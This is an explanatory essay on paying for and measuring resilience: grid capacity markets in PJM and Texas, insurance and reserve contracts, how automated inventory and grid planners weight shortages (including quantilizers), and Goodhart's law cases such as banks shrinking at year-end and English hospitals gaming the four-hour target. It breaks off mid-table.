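Suppose a small grid needs 1,000 MW. Its operator will pay $300 per megawatt-day for the 1,000th megawatt and $5 less for each one after that. Owners of existing plants offer 950 MW at $50 or less, and a developer offers up to 100 MW of new capacity at $250. The operator buys 1,010 MW at $250, including 60 MW from the developer. The owners of existing plants receive at least five times their asking price. Paying them only that price would probably save little, because they would then ask for more.

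If regulators cap the price at $200, the developer drops out. The grid is then 50 MW short, but still pays every existing plant $200.

### Winter Storm Elliott in PJM

A plant that sells capacity and then fails in an emergency owes a penalty, which PJM shares among plants that delivered more than they had to. Winter Storm Elliott tested this arrangement in December 2022. PJM had bought enough capacity that year for a reserve margin of 19.9%, above its target of 14.9%. But on the morning of December 24, breakdowns and fuel shortages knocked out about 47,000 MW, mostly gas-fired, which was nearly a quarter of the region's generating capacity. PJM called on emergency reserves, asked the public to save electricity, and narrowly avoided cutting customers off.

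The penalties ran at roughly $3,000 per megawatt-hour for about 23 hours, so a plant that produced nothing could owe up to $69,000 per megawatt. At that year's main clearing price of $50 per megawatt-day, the plant earned only $18,250 per megawatt for the whole year.

The threat looks weaker to an owner deciding beforehand whether to prepare. If such a storm comes once in twenty years, the penalty averages at most $3,450 per megawatt a year. An owner would therefore refuse to pay $5,000 a year for a guaranteed gas supply, even if the plant were certain to fail in the storm without it.

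PJM charged about $1.8 billion in penalties, and many owners challenged them. In December 2023 the federal energy regulator, FERC, approved a settlement that cut the total to about $1.2 billion. The owner of two gas plants in Illinois had already filed for bankruptcy, citing its penalties. Owners who expect to negotiate a penalty down, or to escape part of it through bankruptcy, have less reason to prepare. But very large penalties make selling capacity riskier, so owners may demand a higher price for it.

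PJM has since changed how it accredits plants, although it is a separate question whether the new figures match what the plants can deliver.

### Higher prices and a shortage

PJM's capacity price rose from $28.92 per megawatt-day for 2024/25 to $269.92 for 2025/26. In July 2026, the auction for 2028/29 cleared at the FERC-approved cap of $325. The region was still 6,831 MW short of its requirement, with a reserve margin of 14.7% against a target of 20%, according to PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026). The previous auction had fallen about 6,500 MW short. PJM (2026) said these were the first two auctions in which the region as a whole missed its requirement, and that the shortage means more risk but not necessarily blackouts.

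PJM had plenty of slack a few years earlier. Its *2027/2028 Base Residual Auction Reserve Target Shortfall Report* (2026) recounts that owners closed about 54,000 MW of plants between 2011 and 2023, roughly the capacity of the whole New York grid. The closures looked efficient because new gas plants replaced the old coal plants while demand stayed fairly flat, but in the process the region "consumed its historical capacity surplus". A price of $28.92 brings in only about $10,600 a year per megawatt, which gives the owner of an ageing plant little reason to keep it open.

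Then the demand forecast rose sharply, mainly because of data centres. A very large data centre can start drawing power within 12 to 18 months, much sooner than anyone can build a power plant. Utility Dive reported that PJM's independent market monitor attributed $6.5 billion of the previous auction's $16.4 billion cost to data centres, including $6.2 billion to data centres not yet built.

This history fits the omission view quite well. The auction was designed to buy a target reserve as cheaply as possible, and for years it bought more than the target. But it gave owners hardly any reward for keeping capacity that would be useful only if the forecast was badly wrong.

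### Why a higher price might not have helped

PJM estimated that without the price limits, the July auction price would have been about $555 per megawatt-day in most of the region and $777 in northern Illinois. Customers would have paid up to $13.3 billion more, for only 77 MW of additional capacity.

The estimate reuses the offers owners actually made, and PJM warns that owners might have offered differently without the cap. PJM also held the auction only 23 months before the capacity was due, which is too little time to build most plants. The auction therefore shows that a high price can't quickly produce new plants, but it is weak evidence of what several years of high prices would do.

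Developers also need to believe that a high price will last. Suppose a new plant needs an average of $300 per megawatt-day over 15 years. One auction at $555 followed by fourteen at $150 would give it an average of only $177. *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (Lahvis, Kogishi and colleagues, 2026), a report for New Jersey's utility regulator, concludes that one-year prices are not enough to attract the investment PJM needs. The reasons it gives are uncertainty about future demand and market rules, slow permits and scarce equipment.

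The cap probably discourages some investment. An analyst told Utility Dive that new plants need "significantly more" than $325. But price alone does not explain the shortage. Since 2020, developers have cancelled about 24,000 MW of projects that had signed agreements to connect to the grid, and many other projects with agreements are waiting for local permits or equipment.

### PJM's backstop purchase

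PJM now wants to buy the missing capacity in a one-off purchase. The contracts would last up to 15 years and cost no more than $555 per megawatt-day on average. PJM would divide the cost among electricity suppliers according to growth in demand from large customers such as data centres.

PJM had planned to start taking offers on September 30, 2026, but the day before, FERC suspended the plan for five months. PJM described the plan as "largely accepted", while Howland (2026), in *FERC chair slams PJM ‘mess’*, reported only partial approval and concerns about who would pay. Under the revised plan of October 29, bidding would open on March 1, 2027, and PJM would publish the results on May 10 (PJM Inside Lines, *PJM Files Amended Reliability Backstop Proposal*, 2026).

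By then the purchase may be much smaller. *PJM's revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks* (Howland, 2026) reports that utilities have lowered their forecasts for large customers, and that analysts at the investment bank Jefferies think the purchase could shrink from 6,800 MW to as little as 630 MW. At the maximum price, 6,800 MW would cost about $1.4 billion a year and 630 MW about $130 million. If the new forecasts are right, the delay may have spared customers up to 15 years of payments for capacity they did not need. If they are too low, the region will enter 2028 with too little slack and less time to add more.

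The dispute over forecasts has spread to the regular auction due in December. Howland (2026, *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction*) reported on November 19 that the market monitor and state consumer advocates want PJM to postpone it until data centres are removed from the forecast. PJM had also proposed to cut back supply to large customers that did not bring enough new generation to match their demand, which would have reduced the reserve it needed to buy. FERC rejected most of that plan in October, finding that it intruded on the states' authority and appeared discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*).

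Special purchases can also weaken the ordinary market. Plants with 15-year contracts add to supply and lower later auction prices, which gives other developers a reason to wait for the next special purchase.

### Why Texas shelved its performance credits

After Winter Storm Uri, Texas considered adding a payment for availability to its energy-only market. Under the performance credit mechanism, companies that sell electricity to customers would have paid generators that committed to being available when supplies were tight. Consumer advocates, oil and gas lobbyists and environmental activists worried about the cost, and the legislature limited it to $1 billion a year.

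That limit left too little money to pay for new plants. The $1 billion comes to about $34 per megawatt-day when spread over the roughly 80,000 MW that Texas could call on in the winter of 2021. ERCOT and the independent market monitor estimated that the credits would add 780 MW, when the state needed 10,000 MW to meet its reliability standard (The Texas Tribune). The state's utility commission voted unanimously to shelve the idea in December 2024, although its chairman said it might be appropriate to reconsider it later (Utility Dive).

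Texas has turned to narrower measures. *High-Impact Policy Discussions in the Stakeholder Process* (Zerwas, 2026) described them to ERCOT's board in February. One is a new reserve service that would pay plants to stand ready in case forecasts of supply or demand are wrong. ERCOT was still debating whether to use it to also encourage new capacity. Another pays plants to secure fuel for emergencies, and for the winter of 2026–27 ERCOT planned to extend it to plants that store gas off-site. Texas has also begun using a single calculation to choose which plants generate and which stand by. This makes better use of existing slack but doesn't directly pay anyone to build more.

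### When insurance rewards a buffer

Insurers can reward slack by charging less to firms that have it. In the earlier example, a buffer costs 10 a year and prevents a 2% yearly chance of losing 1,000. An insurer that covers the whole loss can take up to 20 off the premium of a firm with the buffer, and any discount above 10 makes the buffer worth buying.

The insurer has to check that the buffer exists. If inspection costs 5 a year, the insurer can offer a discount of 15, which covers the buffer's cost of 10. If inspection costs 12, the discount can be only 8, and firms will go without the buffer. Insurance discounts therefore suit sprinklers and backup generators, which an inspector can easily see, better than experienced staff or a flexible production line. The insurer could instead make each firm pay the first part of any loss. Once that part exceeds 500, the buffer saves the firm more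 than 10 a year on average, and nobody needs to inspect it.

However, an insurer considers only the losses it covers. A policy on a parts factory might reward the owner for installing sprinklers, but not for reducing the losses of customers whose assembly lines would stop. Insurance also pays in money, which could help to rebuild the Aisin factory after its fire but could not supply the valves Toyota needed that week.

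Like the shared fund described earlier, an insurer needs far more money to cover disasters that hit everybody at once, which raises the premium. Suppose an insurer covers 100 firms, each with a 2% yearly chance of losing 1,000, and wants to be able to pay every claim in at least 99% of years. It needs 6,000 if the losses are independent and 100,000 if a single disaster would hit every firm. If investors supply whatever the premiums don't cover and want an extra 5% a year for the risk, the premium is about 22 per firm in the first case and 67 in the second, although the average loss per firm is 20 in both.

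Many firms would refuse to pay 67, and some insurers would exclude the risk rather than offer cover that so few firms want. In principle, the high premium makes a buffer more attractive, since a firm that would otherwise insure saves far more than 20 by preventing the loss. But if no policy is available, the firm has no premium to reduce and may hope for a government rescue instead.

Insurers can spread some of these risks by selling them to investors around the world. A hurricane in Florida may ruin a local insurer but barely affect an investor with holdings in many countries. This works less well for a pandemic, which can lower the value of most of the investor's other holdings at once.

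### Contracts that reserve capacity or stock

A buyer who will need goods in an emergency can pay a supplier to keep them ready. Toyota, for example, helps its suppliers pay for chip stocks. The buyer has to make sure the supplier has not promised the same reserve to somebody else. Suppose a supplier keeps 100 spare ventilators and promises all of them to each of five hospitals. This is a cheap way to share them if the hospitals have emergencies at different times, but in a pandemic, when all five need them at once, each hospital gets only 20.

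Since October 2024, Medicare has offered to help small, independent American hospitals keep a six-month buffer stock of essential medicines. It pays its share of the cost of holding the stock, but not for the medicines themselves. Suppose a hospital's six-month stock of a drug is worth $30,000. If holding it costs 10% of its value per year and Medicare's share is 40%, Medicare pays $1,200 a year and the hospital pays the other $1,800. The payment will probably persuade hospitals that were already close to buying a stock, but not those that are short of money.

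The scheme deals sensibly with two common problems. It discourages hoarding, because a hospital can't start claiming for a drug that is already in shortage. It also avoids creating a reserve that can't be used when needed, because a hospital that built its stock earlier can use it during the shortage and keep receiving the payment. But the scheme adds to the national reserve only if manufacturers make more. If a hospital buys its stock from a wholesaler that doesn't replace what it sold, the country has no more medicine than before.

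Long contracts can also pay for new capacity. In June 2026, PJM began matching large electricity customers with companies that could supply them from new plants, batteries or reductions in other customers' demand. These contracts often last ten years or more, which gives a developer the steady income that an auction for one year of capacity can't.

### What the payment adds

The most useful figure for judging these schemes is the total payment divided by the capacity that would not exist without it.

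| Scheme | Yearly payment | Extra capacity | Payment per extra megawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| PJM's July 2026 auction with no price limits, compared with the actual auction | $13.3 billion | 77 MW | $173 million |
| Texas performance credits, if they cost the full $1 billion | $1 billion | 780 MW | $1.3 million |
| PJM's original backstop purchase at its maximum price, if all the capacity is additional | $1.4 billion | 6,800 MW | $0.2 million |

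The PJM auction and the Texas credits look expensive because they pay existing plants as well as new ones. In the actual July auction, new and upgraded plants supplied 525 MW and will earn about $62 million, or 0.4% of the $16.4 billion total. The auction cleared 3,733 MW more than the previous one, mainly because PJM raised its accreditation figures and fewer existing plants stayed out.

Paying existing plants can be worthwhile because some would close without the money, and an old plant that needs $50 per megawatt-day to stay open is a much cheaper source of slack than a new one that needs $300. If a government paid only new plants, some of them would merely replace old plants that had closed for lack of money. Any payment beyond what plants need to stay open is a transfer from customers to owners, which may be unfair but doesn't use up labour or materials.

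The backstop figure assumes that developers would have built none of the capacity without the purchase. If they would have built half of it anyway, perhaps under a contract with a data centre, the payment per extra megawatt doubles to $0.4 million a year.

Past prices are a poor guide to how much capacity the payments added. PJM had a lower reserve margin when it paid $325 (14.7%) than when it paid $28.92 (20.4%), but only because scarcity drives up the price. Plants whose owners announced closures before prices jumped would be better evidence. If many of those owners changed their minds while plants with similar costs in regions without a capacity market closed on schedule, the payments probably preserved real slack.

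## How can resilience be written into the objective of an automated planner?

Payments for spare stock achieve little if a firm's planning program counts the stock only as a cost and keeps cutting it. Protecting the stock requires expressing the risk of running short in a form the program can use in its calculations. The main options are to put a price on shortages, set a hard minimum for stock, limit the probability of a shortage, or penalize the worst cases.

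### Two plans and 100 scenarios

Suppose a firm compares two plans over 100 equally likely scenarios. Plan A holds no spare stock. It costs 100 in 99 scenarios and 1,100 in the other, when a supplier fails. Plan B holds enough stock to cover the failure and always costs 112. Plan A costs 110 on average, so a program that minimizes average cost will choose it.

Assigning a higher cost to failure can reverse this. If the firm also counts 500 of harm to its customers, A costs 115 on average and the program chooses B. The program switches to B once the total loss from a failure exceeds 1,200.

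A hard minimum requires the planner to keep a set amount of stock. This avoids having to estimate the loss or its probability, but someone still has to decide how much stock is enough.

A limit on the probability of failure rules out A if the firm allows failure in at most 0.5% of cases, but not if it allows 1%. The limit does not account for how bad the failure is. If a firm uses the limit instead of putting a price on failure, a plan that costs 90 in ordinary scenarios and 100,000 in the bad one will pass at 1% and look cheaper than either A or B.

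Conditional value at risk (CVaR) does account for severity, because it averages outcomes over the worst cases. Shu and Mays used it to represent cautious investors. In the worst 5% of these scenarios, plan A costs 1,100 once and 100 four times, so its CVaR is 300, while plan B's is 112. Like those investors, the firm can combine CVaR with average cost, giving CVaR a weight *w* and average cost a weight 1 − *w*.

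Plan A then scores 110 + 190*w* and B scores 112, so B wins once *w* is above about 0.011. A tiny weight is enough here because the two plans have nearly the same average cost. With a large weight, the program can spend far too much on protection. At *w* = 0.5, A scores 205, so the program would accept a safe plan costing up to 205 to avoid an average loss of 10. That might suit a firm that the loss would bankrupt, but hardly any others.

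CVaR is also fairly easy to compute. It is the lowest value of *t* + (average excess over *t*)/0.05 across all thresholds *t*. For plan A the best threshold is 100, which gives 100 + 10/0.05 = 300. An ordinary linear program can find this threshold while it chooses the plan. A probability limit is harder because the program has to determine, scenario by scenario, which failures to allow.

These calculations depend on which scenarios the firm includes. If it draws 100 scenarios at random and the supplier fails in 1% of cases, there is a 37% chance that none of the 100 includes the failure. Plan A will then appear to cost 100 even in the worst scenarios, and no weight on CVaR will rule it out. Searching over many plans makes this worse, for the same reason as the optimizer's curse.

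### Penalties compared with limits

In the invented hospital with 100 beds, a rule that kept ten beds free cost $1,000 a bed. If the hospital replaces the rule with a fixed credit to the program for each free bed, the program fills every bed when the credit is below $1,000. Between $1,000 and $3,000, it leaves ten free, as it did under the rule. Just above $3,000, it leaves 30 free because it stops admitting medical patients.

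The two methods give different results when circumstances change. Suppose the credit is $1,500 and the income from a medical patient, after treatment costs, rises from $3,000 to $3,500. An extra bed is now worth $2,000 to the hospital, which is more than the credit, so the program fills all ten. Under the rule, the beds would have stayed free, at a cost of $2,000 each. Whether they should stay free depends on why the income rose. If patients now need the treatment more, filling the beds may be right. If an insurer has merely changed its payments, the danger of an epidemic is the same as before, and the case for the reserve is just as strong.

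A rule has the opposite weakness of being too rigid in an emergency. If a planner must always keep a bed free, it can't give that bed to a patient who needs it. If the objective instead includes a credit for keeping the bed free, the planner will use the bed once treating someone is worth more than the credit.

One compromise is a credit that rises as the reserve shrinks. The hospital might value the tenth free bed at $1,000 and the last remaining one at $50,000. The program could then use part of the reserve on a busy day but would keep the rest for an emergency.

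### The Texas reserve demand curve

Electricity grids use a sliding scale of this kind, called an operating reserve demand curve. Texas introduced one in 2014. As reserves fell, it raised the price of electricity even before there was a shortage, which ERCOT (2025) explains was meant to keep plants running and encourage customers to use less. In simplified form,

price adder = (value of lost load − energy price) × probability of shortfall.

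If the value of lost load is $9,000 per MWh, the energy price is $50 per MWh and the chance of a shortfall is 5%, the adder is ($9,000 − $50) × 0.05 = $447.50 per MWh. This is the same *p* × *L* calculation as in the spare hospital bed example, repeated every few minutes.

ERCOT estimated the probability from its past forecasting errors. Mickey (2016), in *Other Binding Document, Methodology for Implementing Operating Reserve Demand Curve (ORDC)*, describes how ERCOT compared the reserves it had expected an hour ahead with the reserves it actually had, then fitted a separate bell curve to the differences for each season and time of day. ERCOT also set a minimum level of reserves and treated the probability as 100% whenever reserves were at or below it.

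Suppose the errors average zero with a standard deviation of 1,000 MW, the minimum is 3,000 MW, and the value of lost load is $5,000. With 5,000 MW in reserve, the chance of falling below the minimum is about 2.3% and the adder is $113. The adder rises to $785 at 4,000 MW and $4,950 at 3,000 MW, where it brings the full price to $5,000.

Officials also adjusted these inputs to get the investment they wanted. King recounts in *Evolution and Value of the ERCOT Operating Reserve Demand Curve* that they shifted the probability curve in 2019 and again in 2020 to raise the adders. Starting in January 2022, they raised the minimum from 2,000 to 3,000 MW and set the value of lost load at $5,000. That lower value would have cut the adder in the first example to $247.50. Brattle's *Value of Lost Load Study for the ERCOT Region* (2024) records that ERCOT later recommended an estimate of $35,000, which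 would raise the adder to $1,747.50. With the same formula, the choice of failure cost changes the result sevenfold. Officials have to choose some value, but they can revise it as they learn more, much as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell recommend for any proxy.

Under the old system, ERCOT bought reserves a day ahead, and the adder only approximated the result of choosing energy and reserves together. Since December 5, 2025, one program has chosen both together throughout the day. Separate demand curves for each type of reserve have replaced the single curve. ERCOT's *TAC Report* (2025) describes them as penalty prices for reserve shortages. If the value of lost load is $5,000, the penalties for the first 3,000 MW run from $5,000 to $9,052 per megawatt, and they fall as reserves grow beyond that.

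The program can therefore trade reserves against energy. If another megawatt of energy would cost $400 and the curve values the last megawatt of reserve at $250, the program uses that reserve to generate energy. It should not do this with the first 3,000 MW of reserves in ordinary conditions, because generators may not offer energy at more than $5,000.

ERCOT (2025) projected that the change would save more than $1 billion a year. Collins (2026), in *Commercial Markets Update*, reported in February that ERCOT was ordering plants to run outside the market much less often. During Winter Storm Fern, a large generating unit in central Texas failed, and power flowing out of south Texas briefly exceeded the safe limit. ERCOT credits the program with moving reserves to other plants to relieve the overload, with little manual work. But ERCOT also relied on mobile generators and on Braunig Unit 3,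 a plant kept available under a special contract. The program used the available slack well, but some of that slack existed because ERCOT had paid for it separately.

The new system has not yet faced a serious shortage. Demand reached a record 91,134 MW on July 22, 2026, yet ERCOT (2026) issued only two notices that month, one for a solar storm and the other because a planning program had failed to finish. Reserves were already plentiful before the change. According to McDonald's *Overview of 2025 State of the Market Report for ERCOT* (2026), reserves averaged more than 11,000 MW in 2025, compared with about 5,000 MW from 2016 to 2022, mainly because companies had built solar farms and batteries.

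With so much in reserve, the adder averaged $0.02 per MWh in 2025, down from $6.94 in 2022. A plant that ran all year would have earned about $175 per megawatt from it, down from about $61,000. Shortage pricing has stayed minimal under the new curves. The formula should produce low prices when a shortfall is very unlikely, but those prices give an owner deciding whether to keep an old plant almost no income from scarcity.

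McDonald, who directs the independent market monitor, partly blames ERCOT for the low prices. Since Winter Storm Uri, ERCOT has bought larger reserves and has ordered plants to run for thousands of plant-hours a year, compared with 202 to 613 from 2017 to 2020. These extra reserves hold down the price that is supposed to attract new plants. ERCOT argues that it needs them because wind and solar output varies and batteries run down. McDonald answers that if those risks were substantial, they would have caused shortages, but shortages have become much rarer.

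This answer is convincing for everyday risks such as a cloudy evening, but weak for a storm that comes once in thirty years, because we would expect a few quiet years either way. McDonald's point about prices still stands. A grid that combines a price on shortfalls with generous minimums will have more slack today, but the minimums weaken the price's effect on what companies build.

### What retailers' stock planners optimize

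Online retailers now use AI programs to decide how much stock to order. Many use reinforcement learning, in which a program tries different decisions, usually in a simulation, and learns which ones score best. Madeka and colleagues (2022) described an early version, adopted by Amazon, that runs an ordering rule through a simulation and adjusts the rule to reduce the total loss. *Structure-Informed Deep Reinforcement Learning for Inventory Management* (Maggiar, Eisenach and colleagues, 2025), also by Amazon researchers, applies the approach to classic stock problems, including cases where a customer who finds nothing in stock buys nothing and the firm loses the sale. Its program learns only from the history a firm would really have. This avoids unrealistic assumptions about demand but does not train the program to prepare for disasters missing from that history.

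Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce company, has published the most detail about a recent system. Xie, Hao and colleagues (2026) report in *DeepStock* that since October 2025 the system has managed all the stock that Alibaba itself sells on its Tmall site, more than a million combinations of product and warehouse.

The program's objective penalizes shortages. It combines the stockout rate, which is the share of days that end with a product out of stock, with turnover time, which is average stock divided by average daily sales. In one published test, a one-percentage-point fall in the stockout rate counted about as much as a two-day fall in turnover time. For a product that sells ten units a day, the program would therefore cut 20 units of stock if this added fewer than about 3.7 stockout days a year. Alibaba doesn't penalize unmet demand directly because it can't see how many customers would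 have bought a missing product.

This measure has the same weakness as a limit on the probability of failure, because it counts a day the same whether ten customers or ten thousand go without. It also averages over products, so it doesn't distinguish between a thousand products running out at different times and all of them running out in the same week, as they would in a supply crisis.

| Alibaba's evidence | Turnover time | Stockout rate |
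|---|---|---|
| Pilot on 10% of imported products, July 2024 | 9.5 days shorter | 0.83 points lower |
| Imported products, April 2025 | 1 day shorter | No clear change |
| Domestic products, April 2025 | 2 days shorter | No clear change |
| Imported products, July–August 2025 compared with a year earlier | 20% shorter | Not noticeably worse |

The April figures are the most useful because they compare the new system's results with a simulation of the old system under the actual delivery times. Alibaba had chosen the pilot products because their stock was badly managed, so some of them would probably have improved anyway. The comparison between summers doesn't control for other changes.

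Alibaba estimates that the system cut stock by 7%, or 350 million yuan out of an assumed 5 billion, saving 13.3 million yuan a year in the cost of capital. Since ordinary service did not suffer, much of that stock may have been waste. But an extra loss of 400 million yuan once in thirty years because of the lower stock would cancel the saving.

The system would have trouble learning about such a loss. Alibaba aims to retrain it about every six weeks on the latest 90 days of data, and an emergency with a 2% yearly chance has only about a 0.5% chance of starting in any 90-day period. In training, every order arrives in full after a fixed delay, so the program doesn't learn to hold extra stock in case deliveries are late. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that the program may hold too little stock if delivery times vary a lot. They reply that it has worked well in practice, which is good evidence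 about ordinary delays but not about a closed port. Alibaba has modelled supply problems before, in an earlier system that dealt mainly with suppliers who delivered less than the company had ordered during the COVID-19 pandemic.

A program with the right objective can still perform poorly if it searches badly. The successful version learns a target for total stock, then orders the difference between that target and the stock already on hand or expected. When researchers removed this structure and a related one but kept the same objective, the share of days on which the program ran out of stock rose by 10.1 percentage points, even though it held about six more days of stock. A firm that uses a CVaR term could make a similar mistake and pay for slack that protects it poorly.

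### Planners that hold back

A penalty applies only in scenarios that someone has specified, so the objective can't account for an event nobody has imagined. A hard minimum on inventory depends less on scenarios, as Toyota's chip stockpile showed, but someone still had to identify chips as a part to stockpile.

Another approach is to make the planner search less hard, in the hope that it will leave alone the margins that its objective omits. A satisficer takes the first option that is good enough. A quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, starts from a set of options that people trust and chooses at random from the best-scoring share of them, such as the top 10%.

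Suppose a hospital has 1,000 rosters that experienced managers drew up, and the cheapest one is dangerously thin. An optimizer that minimizes cost will choose it. A quantilizer that picks at random from the cheapest 10% has only a 1% chance of doing so. If it picks from the top share *q*, no option is more than 1/*q* times as likely to be chosen as it would be in a random draw from the whole trusted set. This follows from the definition in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022). The method protects well against rare bad options but less well against common ones. If 5% of the rosters are dangerous, the guarantee at *q* = 10% only limits the chance of choosing one to at most 50%.

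A quantilizer can preserve some of the slack in managers' old rosters that nobody wrote down. Suppose the number of spare beds in those rosters follows a bell curve with an average of 30 and a standard deviation of 5, and rosters with fewer spare beds always cost less. The cheapest of the 1,000 rosters will have about 14 spare beds, while the quantilizer's choice will have about 21 on average. The hospital keeps seven more beds without having to specify what they are for. At $36,000 each, they cost about $250,000 a year, and they may not be the beds the hospital needs.

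*Embedded Agency* (2019) asks where a trusted set of options should come from. Old rosters are a reasonable source at first. But if the hospital adds each year's choices to the set and drops the oldest, the average will fall from 30 towards 21 and then lower, so even a cautious program will eventually use up the margin. To avoid this, the hospital would have to keep the original set, although it will fit less well as wards and treatments change.

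*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) judges that quantilizers and satisficers would reduce performance too much to be worthwhile, because they limit optimization on every decision instead of only the dangerous ones. This is a strong objection to using them in general-purpose AI systems, but a hospital might accept the loss for a yearly roster if the alternative were to list every margin it wanted to keep. The paper also discusses training systems to ignore outcomes beyond a short horizon. This may help with other dangers, but it would be a poor way to protect slack, since a program that plans one month ahead places no value on a reserve that may be needed in ten years.

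### When different kinds of resilience conflict

A penalty also needs a definition of a bad outcome. A hospital that turns away ten patients a day for ten days and one that turns away 50 a day for two days both turn away 100. The second recovers much faster, but it turns away five times as many patients a day until then.

*A General Multicriteria Optimization Perspective on Resilience* (Helfrich, Ciolacu and colleagues, 2026) models networks that move goods or services from suppliers to users. It treats four measures of resilience as separate goals: how long the network holds out after a shock, how far service falls at worst, how much service it loses in total, and how long it takes to recover. The model improves resilience subject to a budget and to limits on how far ordinary operations may change, whereas the usual approach minimizes cost subject to a limit on risk.

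They ran it on artificial networks, each facing ten possible shocks. The best plans for a network differed most in recovery time, with a typical range of 21% between the fastest and slowest, compared with about 9% for total loss and for the worst fall in service. A planner who set a target only for total loss could therefore get a very slow recovery without noticing. The way the budget was divided mattered too:

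| Larger share of the budget for | Usual benefit | Usual drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Extra capacity available at all times | Faster recovery (92% of networks) | Deeper fall in service (92%) |
| Protecting existing parts | Shallower fall in service (94%) | Slower recovery (89%) |
| Standby reserves for use after a shock | Service holds out longer (84%) | More total loss (75%) |

The shares add up to 100%, so part of each drawback comes from allocating less to something else. Using spare supplies early usually helped a network hold out longer but tended to delay its recovery.

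The rate at which one goal traded against another varied widely between networks, sometimes by a factor of hundreds. Helfrich and colleagues conclude that no single resilience score can suit every system, and that planners should see the trade-offs before choosing weights. This is sensible for a new port or a hospital network, where people have months to decide. But a program that reassigns reserves every few minutes needs its weights in advance, so officials would have to study the trade-offs first and fix the weights for a season.

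The model leaves some familiar problems unsolved. It assumes that planners can list the possible shocks and estimate their size and length. It also averages each measure over the ten shocks, so a plan can score well despite a terrible result in one of them, unless planners give that shock a large weight or add a term such as CVaR.

### Who chooses the term?

Texas's utility commission ordered the switch to choosing energy and reserves jointly and decided that the penalties should reflect the old reserve curve. A private firm usually makes such choices itself. Alibaba's managers can change the weight on stockouts in the same system used to set their business goals, so they can ask for more or less slack whenever they want.

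Suppose the firm bears only half of the supplier failure's cost. Plan A then costs the firm 105 on average and 200 in the worst 5% of cases, so the planner chooses plan B only if the weight on CVaR is above about 0.074, seven times the earlier threshold. If the firm expects a rescue or is losing customers to a cheaper rival, its managers may prefer a weight of zero. A regulator could require a higher weight, but the firm would normally supply the scenarios. If it left out the supplier failure, the planner would choose plan A at any weight.

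## What happens when resilience measures become targets?

A firm that leaves an inconvenient failure out of its scenarios improves its risk score without becoming safer. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which in its popular form is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The law is named after Charles Goodhart, the economist behind the taxi parable, who observed in 1975 that statistical relationships tend to break down when officials use them for control.

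Suppose a health ministry wants hospitals that can cope with an epidemic, and rewards them for spare beds. Beds only roughly measure what the ministry wants, so a hospital can earn the reward by buying beds without hiring nurses to staff them. If the ministry instead rewards short waits in emergency departments, those waits may no longer indicate spare staff as they once did, because a hospital can also shorten them by taking nurses from the wards. Under either rule, someone can also falsify the figures. Counting only staffed beds would remove the reward for unstaffed ones, and an audit might catch false figures. Neither would stop a hospital from taking nurses from the wards, since the waits really would be short.

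### Banks at year-end

The largest international banks must hold extra capital because their failure would do so much damage. The Basel Committee, which sets the international rules, scores each bank on its size, complexity, links to other institutions and similar indicators. A bank that scores between 130 and 229 must hold extra capital worth 1% of its risk-weighted assets, and one that scores between 230 and 329 must hold 1.5%. The scores have mostly used figures from the last day of the financial year.

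Suppose a bank with 1,000 billion euros of risk-weighted assets has a score of 240 for most of the year. If it lets some short-term loans expire in late December and renews them in January, its score might be 225 on the day it is measured. The bank then needs 5 billion euros less capital, even though its failure would still do as much damage in the other 51 weeks.

Behn, Mangiante and colleagues (2019) found in a European Central Bank paper, *Behind the Scenes of the Beauty Contest*, that systemically important banks cut a range of activities at year-end. Banks may have other reasons to make cuts in December, but the cuts were larger at banks with more to gain from a lower score. In 2024 the Basel Committee proposed basing the score on averages over the year. If the bank in the example cut its score by 15 points for one week, its average would fall by only about 0.3 points.

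### The four-hour target

In the early 2000s, the British government told English hospitals to admit, transfer or discharge nearly all emergency patients within four hours. It published performance ratings, and managers of failing hospitals could lose their jobs. In *What's Measured Is What Matters*, Bevan and Hood (2006) report that the share of patients who stayed longer than four hours fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% between April and June 2004.

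Gaming accounts for some of that improvement. Some hospitals brought in extra staff and cancelled planned operations during the period that counted towards their rating, much as banks shrink in December. Ambulances queued outside some departments until the hospital was confident of treating the patients within the target time. Ambulance services had their own target of reaching life-threatening calls within eight minutes, and inspectors found evidence that about a third of the services had "corrected" their recorded times.

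Yet the four-hour target seems to have saved lives. In *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, Jonathan Gruber, Thomas Hoe and George Stoye (2018) estimated how long patients would have waited without the target, based on the unusual number who left just before four hours. They concluded that the target cut waits by 19 minutes and mortality by 14% among affected patients, probably because doctors treated them sooner. Doctors also admitted more patients to the wards, so part of the improvement in emergency departments came from using more beds elsewhere.

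### How much is a power plant worth in a storm?

A grid operator that pays for capacity must decide in advance how much capacity to credit to each plant. The grid operator PJM used to reduce a plant's maximum output by its average breakdown rate, so a 100 MW plant that was broken down 5% of the time could sell 95 MW. This method works if plants break down independently, but many failed together in Winter Storm Elliott.

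Since the 2025/26 capacity year, PJM has based the credit on how much a plant helps when the grid is short of power. Graf's *Resource Adequacy Risk Modeling and Capacity Accreditation in PJM* outlines the calculation. PJM takes daily weather from the 1970s onwards and matches each day with plants' recorded performance on a day with a similar temperature. Plants that failed together in past cold spells therefore fail together in the simulation. PJM then works out how much a little more capacity of each type would reduce shortages. If one extra megawatt that never failed would prevent 10 MWh of shortages a year, and one extra megawatt of a certain type of gas plant would prevent 7, that type gets 70% credit, even if it runs well in mild weather.

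A few very cold days now have a large effect on what owners earn. In 2025 PJM's market monitor proposed removing from the data how plants performed during Elliott and a cold spell in January 2014. PJM (2025) objected that this would greatly reduce the modeled risk and move much of it from winter to summer. If plants have improved since those storms, the old data may understate what they can do. But removing the data would bring the model closer to a record that contains no disasters. In August 2025 PJM's members, who include plant owners, voted on several proposals to change the method. None won the necessary two-thirds majority, according to PJM's *Effective Load Carrying Capability Senior Task Force Monthly Progress Report* (2026).

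### What plants delivered in Winter Storm Fern

Winter Storm Fern, in January 2026, was the first serious test of the new credits. *Winter Storm Fern Shows the Value of Transmission and Diverse Generation* (Goggin, 2026) compares plants' output at peak demand with their credit in PJM and two neighbouring regions, MISO and SPP. Goggin works for a consultancy and wrote the report for an advocacy group. It argues for more transmission lines and fewer obstacles to wind and solar power.

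| At peak demand | PJM | MISO | SPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gas capacity credited (MW) | 76,829 | 57,991 | 31,303 |
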